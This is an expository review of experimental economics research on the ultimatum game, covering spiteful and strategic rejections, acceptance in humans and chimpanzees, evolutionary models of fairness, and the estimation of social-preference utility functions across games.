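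A larger study looked at whether people also punish unfairness towards someone else. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, had 453 residents of the Tokyo suburbs play the ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game. In the third-party game, an observer sees how a dictator divides 1,500 yen with a recipient, and can then spend their own money to reduce the dictator's earnings by four times what they spend. The researchers treat this punishment as altruistic because the dictator has done nothing to the observer. They call people spiteful if they reject unfair ultimatum offers but don't punish unfair dictators.

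The researchers also combined seven other games, including dictator and prisoner's dilemma games, into a score for prosocial behavior with an average of about zero. The last row follows from the totals they report:

| Punished unfair dictators | Rejected unfair offers | People | Average prosocial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 61 | 0.53 |
| Yes | Yes | 144 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 119 | −0.33 |
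| No | No | 129 | −0.29 |

People who rejected an unfair offer were, on average, no more prosocial than other people, but they included two very different groups that a researcher could not have told apart by looking only at the rejections. Of the 263 rejecters, 144 also paid to punish on someone else's behalf and were generous elsewhere. The other 119 did not pay to punish and were fairly selfish elsewhere.

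The 119 may not be spiteful, however. They scored about the same as the people who neither rejected nor punished, so their behavior in the other games looks selfish rather than malicious. A fixed negative λ doesn't fit them well either. Rejecting 300 of the 1,500 yen costs the responder 300 and the proposer 1,200, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below −0.25. An observer who punishes the dictator faces the same ratio, paying 1 yen to take away 4, so anyone spiteful enough to reject 300 yen should also punish. These people seem to have resented being treated badly themselves. Yamagishi and colleagues similarly propose that such rejecters see an unfair offer as a threat to their status.

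Yamagishi and colleagues also suggest that this spiteful group enjoys seeing the proposer suffer. They base this on brain scans showing that the left caudate nucleus, a region involved in processing rewards, was larger in this group than in people who punished in both games. But the size of a brain region does not establish what a person enjoys, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly shown that a larger caudate is more active during punishment.

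People's own offers provide another test of why they reject low ones. Someone who rejects low offers because they are unfair should not make low offers, whereas a spiteful person might do both. Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2015) used this test in *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* to interpret an earlier finding that impatient people reject more often. If impatient people have a stronger immediate urge to be fair, they should also offer more as proposers, but if they have a stronger urge to outdo the other player, they should offer less.

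The researchers had 713 residents of Granada in Spain play as both proposer and responder, and choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Compared with the most patient people, the most impatient demanded about 5.8 percentage points more of the sum as responders and offered about 4.4 points less as proposers. The researchers controlled for mathematical ability. The differences also don't seem to arise because impatient people are worse at predicting what others will do. That should have lowered their own expected earnings, but only their partners' were significantly lower.

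Espín and colleagues conclude that impatience goes with spite. Impatient people both offered less and rejected more, which counts against fairness as the motive for their extra rejections. But an impatient person could be greedy as a proposer and easily offended as a responder without wanting others to have less for its own sake. Low offers also depend on what proposers expect, and the researchers did not use stated beliefs to rule out that impatient people were more optimistic about acceptance. The effects are also small, at less than a third of a standard deviation for either choice, so impatience identifies few of the people who reject out of spite.

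### Which conclusions need a second game

Rejections alone support some conclusions. If people in one-shot games turn down 2 dollars too often for carelessness to explain it, many of them care about something besides their own money. Each deliberate rejection also shows that this concern was worth at least 2 dollars to the responder. Altruism towards the proposer can't be the reason they reject.

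To find out which concern led someone to reject a low offer, a researcher has to observe that person in at least one more game. Someone who also rejects an 8 to 2 split chosen by dice probably dislikes the inequality itself or the other player's gain. Someone who rejects even when doing so leaves the gap between the two players' payoffs unchanged wants to punish or feels insulted, and the impunity game can help separate these two motives. Calling the punishment altruistic requires evidence that the person would also pay to punish unfairness towards others.

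A researcher who observes only one game can easily estimate a precise value for the wrong motive. Suppose a responder rejects 2 dollars out of 10 to punish the proposer for choosing that split. A researcher who takes the rejection as evidence of an α above 1/3 will wrongly predict that the responder would reject the same split just as readily if a roll of the dice had produced it.

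## Accepting low offers: self-interest, goodwill or strategy

When a responder accepts 2 dollars out of 10, the simplest explanation is that they prefer 2 dollars to nothing. But a responder who wishes the proposer well would also accept, and so might one who dislikes the split but hopes for a better offer next time.

### What one acceptance rules out

A linear altruist who deliberately accepts a split of 8 to 2 must have a λ of at least −0.25, and an inequity-averse responder who does so must have an α of at most 1/3. One acceptance therefore rules out strong spite and a strong dislike of being behind, but it puts no upper limit on λ. The split is worth 2 to a selfish responder and 10 to one with a λ of 1, who cares about the proposer's money as much as their own, so both accept it.

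Accepting a lower offer narrows the range:

| Accepted offer out of 10 | λ is at least | α is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.67 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A selfish responder might accept even an offer of 0, since they have nothing to gain by rejecting it. The Fijian villagers who accepted offers of 0 could have been selfish or altruistic, and so could the 31 Georgetown students who accepted every offer in Castillo and colleagues' experiment. We also can't infer anything about β when a responder accepts less than half, because β matters only when the responder is ahead.

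An experimenter could learn more by paying responders to reject. Suppose that rejecting the 8 to 2 split gives the responder 3 dollars and the proposer nothing. A selfish responder would reject, while a linear altruist would accept if 2 + 8λ is at least 3, which means λ is at least 0.125. Someone who dislikes being ahead might also accept, because rejecting would put them 3 dollars ahead. With a β of 0.5 and an α of 0, rejecting is worth 1.5 to them and accepting is worth 2. The experiment would not separate these two motives, but a deliberate acceptance would at least show that the responder cared about more than their own money.

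All these limits assume that the responder meant to accept. A responder with an α of 1 values the 8 to 2 split at −4, but with a logit precision of 0.5 they still accept it about 12 percent of the time. A researcher needs several decisions from the same person to distinguish such mistakes from a preference.

### When the same players meet again

Accepting or rejecting an offer can be strategic only if something follows the reply, as in repeated play.

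Suppose a selfish responder plays two rounds with the same proposer, who has 10 dollars to divide each time. The proposer offers 2 in the first round and will offer 2 again if the responder accepts. If the responder rejects, the proposer raises the next offer to 5 with probability q and otherwise repeats the offer of 2. Accepting both offers earns 4 dollars. Rejecting the first offer earns nothing in that round and an expected 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q dollars in the second, so rejecting earns more on average if q is above 2/3. In the second round, the responder accepts any positive offer, because there are no later offers to influence.

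In a longer relationship, rejecting a low offer can be worthwhile even if it is much less likely to bring better offers. If n more rounds follow and the proposer never lowers an offer after raising it, q only has to exceed 2/(3n), which is about 7 percent with ten rounds to come.

However, rejecting low offers early on helps a selfish responder only if the proposer is unsure whether the responder is selfish. A proposer who is certain of it knows that the responder will accept 1 dollar in the last round, whatever happened earlier. Rejecting an earlier offer then achieves nothing, so the selfish responder accepts from the start. The proposer must think that the responder might be someone who would turn down 2 dollars even in the last round. A few people who truly dislike unfair splits can therefore give selfish people a reason to imitate them.

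Rejecting can also drive the proposer away. Suppose a rejected proposer leaves with probability r, in which case the responder gets nothing in the second round. Rejecting then earns an expected (1 − r)(2 + 3q). Even if a proposer who stays is certain to offer 5, this is only 5(1 − r), which is less than 4 when r is above 0.2. The same selfish responder may therefore reject 2 dollars from a proposer who has to stay and accept it from one who can leave.

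An inequity-averse responder can have the same reason to accept. If α is 0.4, accepting 2 is worth −0.4, so this person rejects it in a one-shot game. But suppose the proposer will leave after a rejection, and will otherwise offer 5 or 2 with equal probability in the second round. By accepting now and rejecting only a second low offer, the responder can expect −0.4 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.1, compared with 0 from rejecting now. A researcher who treated the game as one-shot would wrongly conclude from this acceptance that α is at most 1/3.

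The last round is therefore the most informative, provided both players know it is the last. Someone who rejected an offer of 2 early on to get better offers accepts it in the last round, while someone with an α above 1/3 rejects it.

A reply that other people can observe may also affect how they treat the responder. Responders react to an audience even when no further rounds follow. In Ma and colleagues' impunity games, for example, they accepted low offers most often when nobody would know.

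### Whether people who accept are less cooperative

Researchers who study cooperation distinguish weak from strong reciprocity. Guala's *Reciprocity* explains that theorists of weak reciprocity emphasize the benefits of long-term cooperation, such as those that could lead a selfish responder to reject an early offer. Theorists of strong reciprocity emphasize costly punishment, which they think people use even in one-shot games. *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (Fehr and Henrich, 2003) describes strong reciprocity as a willingness to repay gifts and punish violations of cooperation and fairness norms, even in anonymous one-shot encounters with unrelated strangers.

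If repaying kindness and punishing unfairness come from a single preference for fairness, people who accept unfair offers should be less likely to repay kindness. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012) tested this prediction in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*. Their experiments used the ultimatum game, the dictator game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, one player entrusts money to another, who can return some of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do best as a pair if both cooperate, but each earns more by not cooperating.

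Whether people accepted or rejected unfair offers did not correlate with prosocial behavior in the other games, including how much they repaid trust. Participants' answers to questions afterwards suggested that they rejected offers to avoid being put in an inferior position rather than to enforce fairness.

A published comment on the study compared scales of positive reciprocity (repaying kindness) and negative reciprocity (punishing unkindness). The correlation was 0.002, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.012 to 0.016, which implies a sample of roughly 20,000 people. The commentators wrote that, on these data alone, the two kinds of reciprocity seem to be independent, which severely challenges the strong reciprocity model. Yamagishi (2013) responded in *Reply to Egloff et al*. The scales measure general tendencies, so they are better evidence about people's attitudes than about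 who accepts an offer of 2 dollars.

A defender of strong reciprocity could say that the theory describes a population, in which some people repay kindness and others punish unfairness. Both behaviors would still need an explanation. But researchers could no longer take rejecting a low offer as a sign that someone also repays kindness, or accepting one as a sign that they don't.

A correlation can also be near zero because very different people are averaged together, as happened with the rejecters in the later study of Tokyo residents by Yamagishi and colleagues. The 190 people who accepted every unfair offer had an average prosocial score of −0.03, compared with 0.04 for the 263 who rejected at least one. Given the sample size, the true gap is unlikely to exceed about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the accepters were as mixed as the rejecters. The 129 accepters who never paid to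 punish unfair dictators were fairly selfish on average. The 61 who did pay had the highest average score of any group, though not significantly higher than that of the people who both punished and rejected.

Goodwill towards the proposer doesn't easily explain why those 61 accepted. They gave up money to reduce the earnings of dictators who had been just as greedy, which no one with a positive λ towards such people would do. They may have minded unfairness less when they were the victims. The kidney donors whom Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues studied accepted unfair offers about as often as other people, so acceptance was not a sign of unusual altruism in that study either.

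### Chimpanzees that accept every positive offer

Acceptance is even harder to interpret when the experimenter can't explain the rules. Researchers who study the evolution of fairness have disagreed for years about ultimatum games with chimpanzees, in which responders accept almost every offer.

*Bargaining in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Bueno-Guerra, Völter and colleagues) describes the first of these experiments, by Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007). The proposer chose between two divisions of food, such as 5 to 5 or 8 to 2, by pulling a rod that moved the food halfway. The responder could accept by pulling another rod, or reject by not pulling for 60 seconds. Responders never rejected an offer above zero, and proposers did not favor equal splits. Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees maximize their own food and don't care about fairness.

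However, the responders also accepted 56 percent of the offers of zero. Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game*, argue that the responders may not have understood the task, and that the design favored acceptance. The apparatus was complicated, and chimpanzees have strong automatic responses to visible food. To reject an offer, they also had to hold back and wait. In a study by Smith and Silberberg (2010), people who had to wait before they could reject an offer also accepted most offers.

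Proctor and colleagues replaced the apparatus with two tokens. One stood for an equal split of six pieces of food, and the other for five pieces to the proposer and one to the responder. The proposer handed a token to the responder, who could accept by passing it to the experimenter or reject by keeping it for 30 seconds. In a comparison test, the responder had no say. All four proposers chose the equal token more often when they needed the responder's cooperation. Children aged three to five showed a similar pattern.

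No chimpanzee or child rejected an offer, but the experimenters had not taught them that they could. Henrich and Silk (2013), in *Interpretative problems with chimpanzee ultimatum game*, consider this a serious flaw, since the game makes sense only if both players understand what the responder can do. They suggest that the proposers may have been confused, or reluctant to hand the more valuable token to another chimpanzee. Either could have moved their choices towards chance, which with two tokens looks like a shift towards fairness. Two of the three chimpanzee pairs made choices indistinguishable from chance, so the evidence for fairness depends on the remaining pair.

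On Emory University's page *Chimpanzees' Response to (Un)Fairness*, the researchers answer that the main measure of fairness is the proposer's behavior, not the responder's rejections. They add that responders visibly objected to selfish offers, which suggests that the responders understood the game. In one pair, the responder spat water at the proposer three times and hit the mesh between them twice. In a follow-up, *How Fairly do Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game?*, Proctor, Brosnan and de Waal (2013) maintain that the chimpanzees behaved fairly, but concede that it is harder to determine why.

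This answer does not help researchers interpret the acceptances. A responder that doesn't know it can refuse shows no preference by accepting. If the spitting was a reaction to selfish offers, the responder objected to offers it accepted.

Bueno-Guerra and colleagues tried to answer some of these questions by testing six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo in four pairs. The proposer could always choose to take six pieces of food and leave the responder none. The alternative gave the responder three or nine pieces and left the proposer with six or five. Before the game, tests of each chimpanzee alone showed that they paid attention to the food on both sides. When they could reach the other side, for example, they chose three pieces there over none 97 percent of the time. The researchers also shortened the wait needed to reject an offer to 15 seconds and kept the interval between trials constant, so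 accepting didn't bring the next trial sooner.

The responders again accepted every offer above zero and 58 percent of the offers of zero. A selfish responder who understands the game is indifferent to an offer of zero and might well accept it about half the time. A responder who doesn't understand what pulling does might behave the same way.

Accepting offers above zero is weaker evidence against inequity aversion than it appears. The worst of these offers gave the proposer six pieces and the responder three. Under the Fehr and Schmidt function, this is worth 3 − 3α to the responder, so a responder with an α of up to 1 would accept. A responder with an α above 1/3 would reject a split of 8 to 2, so the acceptances in the 2007 experiment are more informative. The offers of zero are the stricter test, because a responder with any positive α should reject them more than half the time, which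 these chimpanzees did not do.

The Leipzig experiment also tested whether chimpanzees reject offers strategically. Each pair played 96 ultimatum trials and switched roles after every trial, so a responder could have rejected offers of zero to get better ones later. Responders lost nothing by rejecting a zero offer, so even a small chance of improving later offers would have made it worthwhile. But they accepted more than half of the zero offers, and proposers became less generous over the sessions. Bueno-Guerra and colleagues suggest that proposers may have been punishing their partners for rejecting. They found almost no sign that the chimpanzees reciprocated one another's generosity.

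### How a habit of rejecting can spread

In evolutionary and learning models, players can come to reject low offers without any taste for fairness. Each simulated player has only two traits, the offer it makes and the lowest offer it will accept. Players who earn more have more offspring, or others copy them more often. Mutations, which represent experiments or copying errors in the learning models, occasionally introduce new strategies.

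Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) explain in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* that the costs of mistakes are central to these models. A responder who rejects 1 euro out of 10 loses 1 euro. If a proposer offers 1 euro and is rejected by a responder who would have accepted 2, the proposer loses the 8 euros he could have kept. Stingy proposers therefore disappear faster than demanding responders. As long as some demanding responders remain, proposers earn more by making higher offers, and as offers rise, responders lose less by being demanding.

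In a model of social learning, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) had players divide 40 units. Let x be the share of responders with a particular minimum. It changes over time as follows:

rate of change of x = (1 − δ)(π − m)x + δ(1/40 − x)

Here π is the average payoff of responders with that minimum, m is the average payoff of all responders, and δ is the mutation rate. The first term makes a minimum more common if responders who use it earn more than average. The second moves every share towards 1/40, as if some responders had replaced their minimum with one of the 40 possible values at random. A similar equation describes the proposers. When the two terms balance, some responders still reject positive offers.

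In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), Rand, Tarnita and colleagues simulated 100 players who each played everyone else in both roles. A player's chance of reproducing was proportional to exp(wπ), where π is their average payoff and w is the strength of selection. If w is 1, a player who earns 0.1 more than another is about 11 percent more likely to reproduce. If w is 0.01, the difference is only 0.1 percent, so chance largely determines which strategies spread. Across a range of selection strengths and mutation rates, the simulated players offered 30 to 50 percent on average and demanded 25 to 40 percent, similar to people in experiments.

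Akdeniz and van Veelen found that both results come mainly from the way the models generate mutations. A mutant's minimum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to the whole sum, so it averages half the sum, while selection keeps most minimums low. If everyone demands 10 percent, nine out of ten mutants demand more. Mutation therefore pushes up both minimums and offers.

Akdeniz and van Veelen made mutations local to remove most of this bias. In their version of Rand and colleagues' model, a mutation changes an offer or a minimum by at most 10 percentage points, and increases are as likely as decreases except near the ends of the scale. Average offers and minimums fell substantially. Bringing them back to realistic levels required much weaker selection in this version, and much higher mutation rates in the model by Gale and colleagues.

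Rand and colleagues had tried local mutations themselves and reported qualitatively similar results. Positive offers and minimums survive in both papers, but they differ on whether selection explains the size of those offers and minimums. Without selection, both averages drift to 50 percent because that is the middle of the scale. A researcher can therefore produce any average between 0 and 50 percent by weakening selection enough. Rand and colleagues respond to a similar objection by pointing out that the most common strategy in their simulations is fair, not just the average. But with the original mutations, this could partly reflect the same upward bias.

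Very weak selection also makes the simulations less realistic. With infrequent mutations, nearly all players have the same strategy at any one time, but that strategy changes drastically over time. In real populations, individuals differ much more from each other, while differences between populations are much smaller. The average offer in the simulations is also below the average minimum that responders accept almost as often as it is above it, whereas real proposers adapt their offers to what responders in their society accept.

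A more basic problem is that in these models, a higher minimum never earns a responder more, because it only leads to more rejections. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that 0 should be the most common minimum and that higher ones should be increasingly rare, which is not what experiments find. They reach a similar conclusion about selfish players in a quantal response equilibrium, where every player makes logit choices given the others' actual behavior. Rand and colleagues instead describe the minimums in their simulations as a broad distribution with a single peak. They also caution that few experiments report the full distribution, and that the results of those few disagree with each other.

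Responders do not seem to learn to accept low offers as they gain experience in the laboratory. According to the encyclopedia article *Ultimatum game*, a review by Cooper and Dutcher (2011) found that experienced players generally accept high offers and reject low ones. If responders were selfish and had not yet learned that rejecting offers costs them money, they should accept low offers more often with experience.

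### Commitment and motive

Rejecting low offers can be profitable if proposers find out the minimum a responder will accept. Nowak and colleagues (2000) proposed a model of this kind, which Akdeniz and van Veelen extend. Suppose proposers discover a responder's minimum with probability k and offer that amount, and otherwise offer 2 dollars out of 10. A responder with a minimum of 5 earns 5k on average, because they reject every offer of 2. A responder with a minimum of 1 earns k + 2(1 − k), or 2 − k, on average. The demanding responder earns more if k is above 1/3, even though every rejection costs them money. Rand and colleagues note that reputation has this effect only if future interactions are likely enough and the reputation system is strong enough.

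A responder can benefit without working any of this out. As Buskens and colleagues mention, anger might have evolved as a commitment device, because proposers treat people better if they expect them to reject unfair offers whatever the cost. Someone who feels this anger may reject 2 dollars from a stranger they will never meet again, without thinking about their reputation. Reputation would then explain why their ancestors evolved the anger, but not what they want when they reject the offer.

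The models specify only the smallest offer a person will accept, not the motive for refusing less. Someone who rejects 2 out of 10 but accepts 3 may dislike inequality with an α of 0.5, follow a rule never to take less than 30 percent, or feel insulted by anything lower. All three would do equally well in the simulations. Fehr and Henrich argue that helping relatives, returning favors and building a reputation don't satisfactorily explain strong reciprocity. Even if reputation does explain its origin, people today could still value fairness for its own sake.

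Someone who grew up where refusing never led to a better offer may accept 2 dollars out of habit, whether they resent the proposer or wish them well. Experimenters can distinguish a habit from a deliberate strategy by changing the circumstances. If they guarantee that a game is anonymous and final, a responder who was rejecting offers to build a reputation should start accepting them, while one who rejects out of habit or anger may continue.

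## Fitting utility functions and testing them on other games

Researchers estimate how much people care about others by looking for the utility function that makes those people's choices most probable. If the function captures something lasting about a person, parameters estimated from one game should also predict that person's choices in another.

### Two acceptance rates, two unknowns

Suppose responders have the Fehr and Schmidt utility function and make logit choices. Rejecting an offer is worth 0, so the log odds of acceptance are η times the value of accepting. An offer of 5 out of 10 is worth 5, and an offer of 2 is worth 2 − 6α:

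Log odds of accepting 5 = 5η

Log odds of accepting 2 = η(2 − 6α)

If η is 1 and α is 0.5, the log odds of acceptance are 5 for the first offer and −1 for the second, so responders accept the first about 99 percent of the time and the second about 27 percent.

A researcher who knows only the two acceptance rates can recover η and α. An equal split leaves no gap between the payoffs, so α doesn't affect the first equation, and dividing the log odds of acceptance by 5 gives an η of 1. The second equation then becomes 2 − 6α = −1, so α is 0.5.

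The parameter η is hard to estimate this way because it depends on how often people reject an equal split, which they rarely do. If 98 percent of people accepted an offer of 5, η would fall to 0.78, though α would rise only to about 0.55. If everyone in the sample accepted it, no finite η would fit. Researchers therefore use many different offers and estimate α and η by maximum likelihood. For each candidate pair, they multiply the probabilities that the model gives to all the choices people made, and keep the pair with the highest product.

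Extra offers also test the model. If the two parameters imply that 73 percent of these responders will accept an offer of 3, but only 40 percent do, the function is wrong.

A researcher can't detect such an error from two acceptance rates alone. Suppose 27 percent of responders always accept 2, the rest never do, and almost everyone accepts 5. The calculation would still give an α of 0.5, which implies that responders are undecided about an offer of 2 when none of them is. It would also give 0.5 if responders didn't mind inequality but found an offer of 2 insulting enough to offset 3 dollars, since 2 − 3 is also −1. The researcher would need several choices from each person to detect the mixture and a different game to detect the insult.

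### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's numbers

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α and β for the whole population instead of estimating them for each individual. They based the α values on responders' rejections in ultimatum games and the β values on proposers' offers, and assumed that people with a high α also tend to have a high β. They then asked whether the same distribution could account for behavior in other games.

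Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked criticized this procedure in 2010. They argued that the ultimatum results are consistent with many distributions, so finding one that also fits other games is weak evidence for the theory. Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism the same year, defending their numbers as a simple calibration consistent with the ultimatum evidence. They also pointed out that the theory's main qualitative predictions don't depend on the exact values.

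In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) measured both parameters for each person. They recruited 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, and analyzed the 61 whose answers gave clear values. Each person stated which offers they would accept in an ultimatum game over 20 pounds. Someone who rejected 4 pounds and accepted 5 had an α of about 0.41.

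To measure β without involving beliefs, the experimenters had dictators choose between keeping all 20 pounds and an equal payoff for both players, which ranged from 0 to 20 pounds each. Keeping everything is worth 20 − 20β, so a dictator who first chose the equal payoff at 11 pounds each had a β of about 0.48.

| Parameter | Fehr and Schmidt's assumption | Blanco and colleagues' measurement |
|---|---|---|
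| α below 0.4 | 30% | 31% |
| α from 0.4 to 0.92 | 30% | 33% |
| α from 0.92 to 4.5 | 30% | 23% |
| α of 4.5 or more | 10% | 13% |
| β below 0.235 | 30% | 29% |
| β from 0.235 to 0.5 | 30% | 15% |
| β of 0.5 or more | 40% | 56% |

The assumed distribution of α was close to the measured one. The assumed and measured distributions of β differed significantly, though not drastically. But α and β were uncorrelated (−0.03), and 23 of the 61 people had a β larger than their α, which the theory rules out.

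The experiment also supports the complaint that ultimatum results are consistent with too many different preferences. Given how these responders behaved, proposers with correct beliefs should have offered half regardless of their own β, so nobody could have inferred β from the offers.

### The same people in four games

Blanco and colleagues then checked whether each person's α and β predicted their ultimatum offers and their choices in a public-good game and a prisoner's dilemma.

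In the public-good game, two players with 10 pounds each decide how much to contribute. Every pound contributed pays each player 70 pence, so it costs the contributor 30 pence. A player who is ahead also reduces their lead by a pound, which is worth the 30 pence only if β is above 0.3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Both get 14 pounds if they cooperate and 10 if they don't. If only one cooperates, that player gets 7 and the other gets 17. A second mover who sees cooperation can cooperate and get 14, or defect and get 17, which is worth only 17 − 10β to a player who dislikes being 10 ahead. Cooperating is better if β is above 0.3. The first mover's decision also depends on beliefs. A first mover who knows the true distribution of β should cooperate if α is below 0.52.

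| Decision | Who should make it | How many should | How many did | Rate among those who should | Rate among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute nothing | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
| Cooperate as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Cooperate after the other cooperates | β above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 46% | 20% |

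In the first three rows, the number of people who made the choice was statistically indistinguishable from the number the theory predicted, but they were largely not the people it predicted. For example, 13 of the 20 people predicted to contribute nothing did contribute. A researcher who had run each game with different participants would have counted all three results as successes for the theory.

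The last row shows the opposite pattern. Far fewer people cooperated than predicted, but those with a high β did so more than twice as often as the others. This was the only one of the four decisions that didn't require players to guess what the other player would do.

With 61 people, the experiment could have missed moderate relationships. The 12-point difference in the first row is compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −13 to 38 points. Each person also made most of these decisions only once, which adds noise. Still, the theory predicts that 33 of the people, given their β, would make an equal offer whatever they expected the responder to do, and 15 of them didn't.

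When Blanco and colleagues fitted a single α and β to everyone's decisions, they got 0.91 and 0.38. Both were significantly above zero and close to the averages that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, 0.85 and 0.315. However, the estimated precision was only about 0.08 per pound. At that precision, a person would choose an option worth 10 pounds more than the only alternative just 68 percent of the time. Precision was low partly because the analysis assumed identical preferences and concentrated on close decisions. But the low precision also shows that statistically significant parameters may be poor predictors of what a particular person will do.

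The participants' choices were correlated across games, so they were not random. Those who cooperated as second movers also tended to offer more in the ultimatum game (a correlation of 0.49), contribute more to the public good (0.41) and cooperate as first movers (0.43). Inequity aversion doesn't explain the correlation between first and second moves, but beliefs could. People who would reciprocate cooperation may expect others to do the same, and so take the risk of cooperating first. Expecting others to be like oneself could also explain why participants who demanded more as responders offered more as proposers (0.40).

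### Three types of students in Zurich

A larger and more varied set of choices can measure more motives and reduce noise. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2016), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had students in Zurich make 117 choices between two ways of dividing points, then make them all again three months later. The analysis covers 160 students who took part both times, after excluding 14 who chose very inconsistently.

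The utility function puts a weight w on the other player's payoff and the rest on one's own:

U = (1 − w)x + wy

The weight w can differ depending on whether the student is ahead or behind. It also shifts by one amount if the other player has just been kind and by another if they have been unkind. The Fehr and Schmidt function is the special case where w equals β when ahead and −α when behind, with no reaction to kindness. The altruism weight λ is w/(1 − w), so a student with a w of 0.25 would pay 33 cents to give the other player a dollar.

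In 39 of the choices, the other player was passive, as in a dictator game. The other 78 added a move by that player. In one, the other player could have settled for 550 points for the student and 530 for themselves. Instead, they let the student choose between two divisions:

- 1,050 for the student and 270 for the other player
- 690 for the student and 390 for the other player

Either division leaves the student better off and the other player worse off, so handing over the choice was kind. A student who picks the second division gives up 360 points to give the other player 120. If students do this more often after the kind move than when they face the same two divisions without it, the difference measures positive reciprocity. Choices after an unkind move measure negative reciprocity in the same way. Students answered by the strategy method, so they didn't have to guess whether the other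 player would make the move.

The researchers first fitted one set of weights to all the students. These weights described an average student who valued the other player's payoff both when ahead and when behind, so the model had to treat it as a mistake whenever students gave up some of their own payoff to reduce the other player's. Up to 20 percent of students did this.

They then used a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population contains a few types, each with its own weights and precision. The model estimates the weights and the size of each type together. It then calculates how likely each student is to belong to each type. Suppose a type makes up 10 percent of the population, and a student's choices are 100 times as probable under that type as under any other. The probability that the student belongs to it is:

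(0.1 × 100) / (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.92

With 117 choices per student, the evidence is usually much stronger than this, and the model assigned almost everyone clearly to one type. The researchers had to set the number of types, and three gave the clearest assignment relative to the model's fit:

| Type | Share of students | Pays when ahead to give the other player $1 | Pays when behind to give the other player $1 |
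|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Behindness-averse | about 10% | not significantly different from zero | nothing, but pays to reduce the other's payoff |

Reciprocity mattered less than the payoffs. It was strongest among the strong altruists. When they were ahead, they would pay $1.59 instead of 86 cents if the other player had been kind, which raises w from about 0.46 to 0.61.

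Bruhin and colleagues report that behindness-averse students would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone who is ahead of them. This figure looks like a mistake, because paying that much in their utility function requires a weight w of about −3.5, which is below the lowest value they say their dictator games can identify. If they applied the formula for generous payments to a negative weight, w would be about −0.44 and the correct amount would be about 30 cents.

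No purely selfish type appeared, but that depends partly on how little it cost to help in the experiment. A moderate altruist who would pay at most 15 cents to give someone a dollar behaves selfishly whenever giving a dollar costs a dollar. No type disliked both earning less and earning more than the other player. But the students were never offered an equal split, and Bruhin and colleagues think such a type might appear in a more representative sample with that option.

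The types' weights and sizes did not change significantly over three months, but individual students sometimes changed type. Of the students the model classed as strong altruists in the second session, 84 percent had been in the same group in the first. Of those it classed as behindness-averse, only 56.5 percent had been in the same group.

### What the types predict

In the second session, the same students also played ten trust games. If the other player trusted them, they could keep all 1,200 points or give up between 0 and 900, depending on the game, to give the other player 900. Personality, cognitive ability and background explained 6 percent of the variation in whether they repaid trust. Adding predictions from the three types raised this to 35 percent. Predictions from separate estimates for each of the 160 students did no better, probably because those estimates also fitted random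 errors. In two games where students could reward or punish the other player, adding the types' predictions raised the explained variation from 3.5 to about 27 percent.

This is much better than the individual predictions in Blanco and colleagues' experiment, but the comparison is uneven. Bruhin and colleagues had 117 choices to work with and predicted behavior only in games where the students moved last. A proposer or a contributor to a public good also acts on beliefs about what others will do, which these choices don't measure.

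Some predictions failed even without that complication. Behindness-averse students were predicted never to repay trust, since they put no positive weight on the other player's payoff, but at low and moderate costs they repaid it almost as often as moderate altruists. Both altruistic types were predicted never to punish, but they did. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that kindness and unkindness were more obvious in these games than in the ones they used for estimation. If so, the weight a person puts on reciprocity depends on the setting, and a researcher would need a theory of what people see as kind to apply an estimate from one setting to another.

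### Direct tests and randomly chosen games

A researcher can sometimes test a utility function without estimating its parameters, by finding a choice that the function rules out for every permitted value. Suppose a dictator and a recipient both start with 10 dollars, and the experimenter triples whatever the dictator sends. Sending 1 dollar leaves the dictator with 9 and the recipient with 13. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, that outcome is worth 9 − 4α to the dictator, while keeping everything is worth 10, so a dictator with these preferences should send nothing. A linear altruist sends money if λ is above 1/3. The economist James Cox included such a game in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (2004), and dictators sent more than a third of their money on average. Inequity aversion can't explain those gifts, but concern for the recipient or a norm of sharing could.

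Experimenters usually pick games that bring out a particular motive, which may exaggerate how much that motive matters in general. *A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games* describes a 2011 attempt to avoid this by choosing payoffs largely at random. In each of 120 games, the first player either ended the game or let the second player choose between two outcomes. Payoffs ranged from about −8 to 8 dollars. Games resembling the ultimatum game make up less than 1 percent of possible games with this structure. The organizers had 116 participants at Harvard play 60 games each, and invited researchers to submit models to predict choices in another 120 games with new participants.

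In the first 120 games, the correlation between the selfish prediction and actual choice rates was 0.98 for second players and 0.88 for first players, who have to anticipate someone else's choice.

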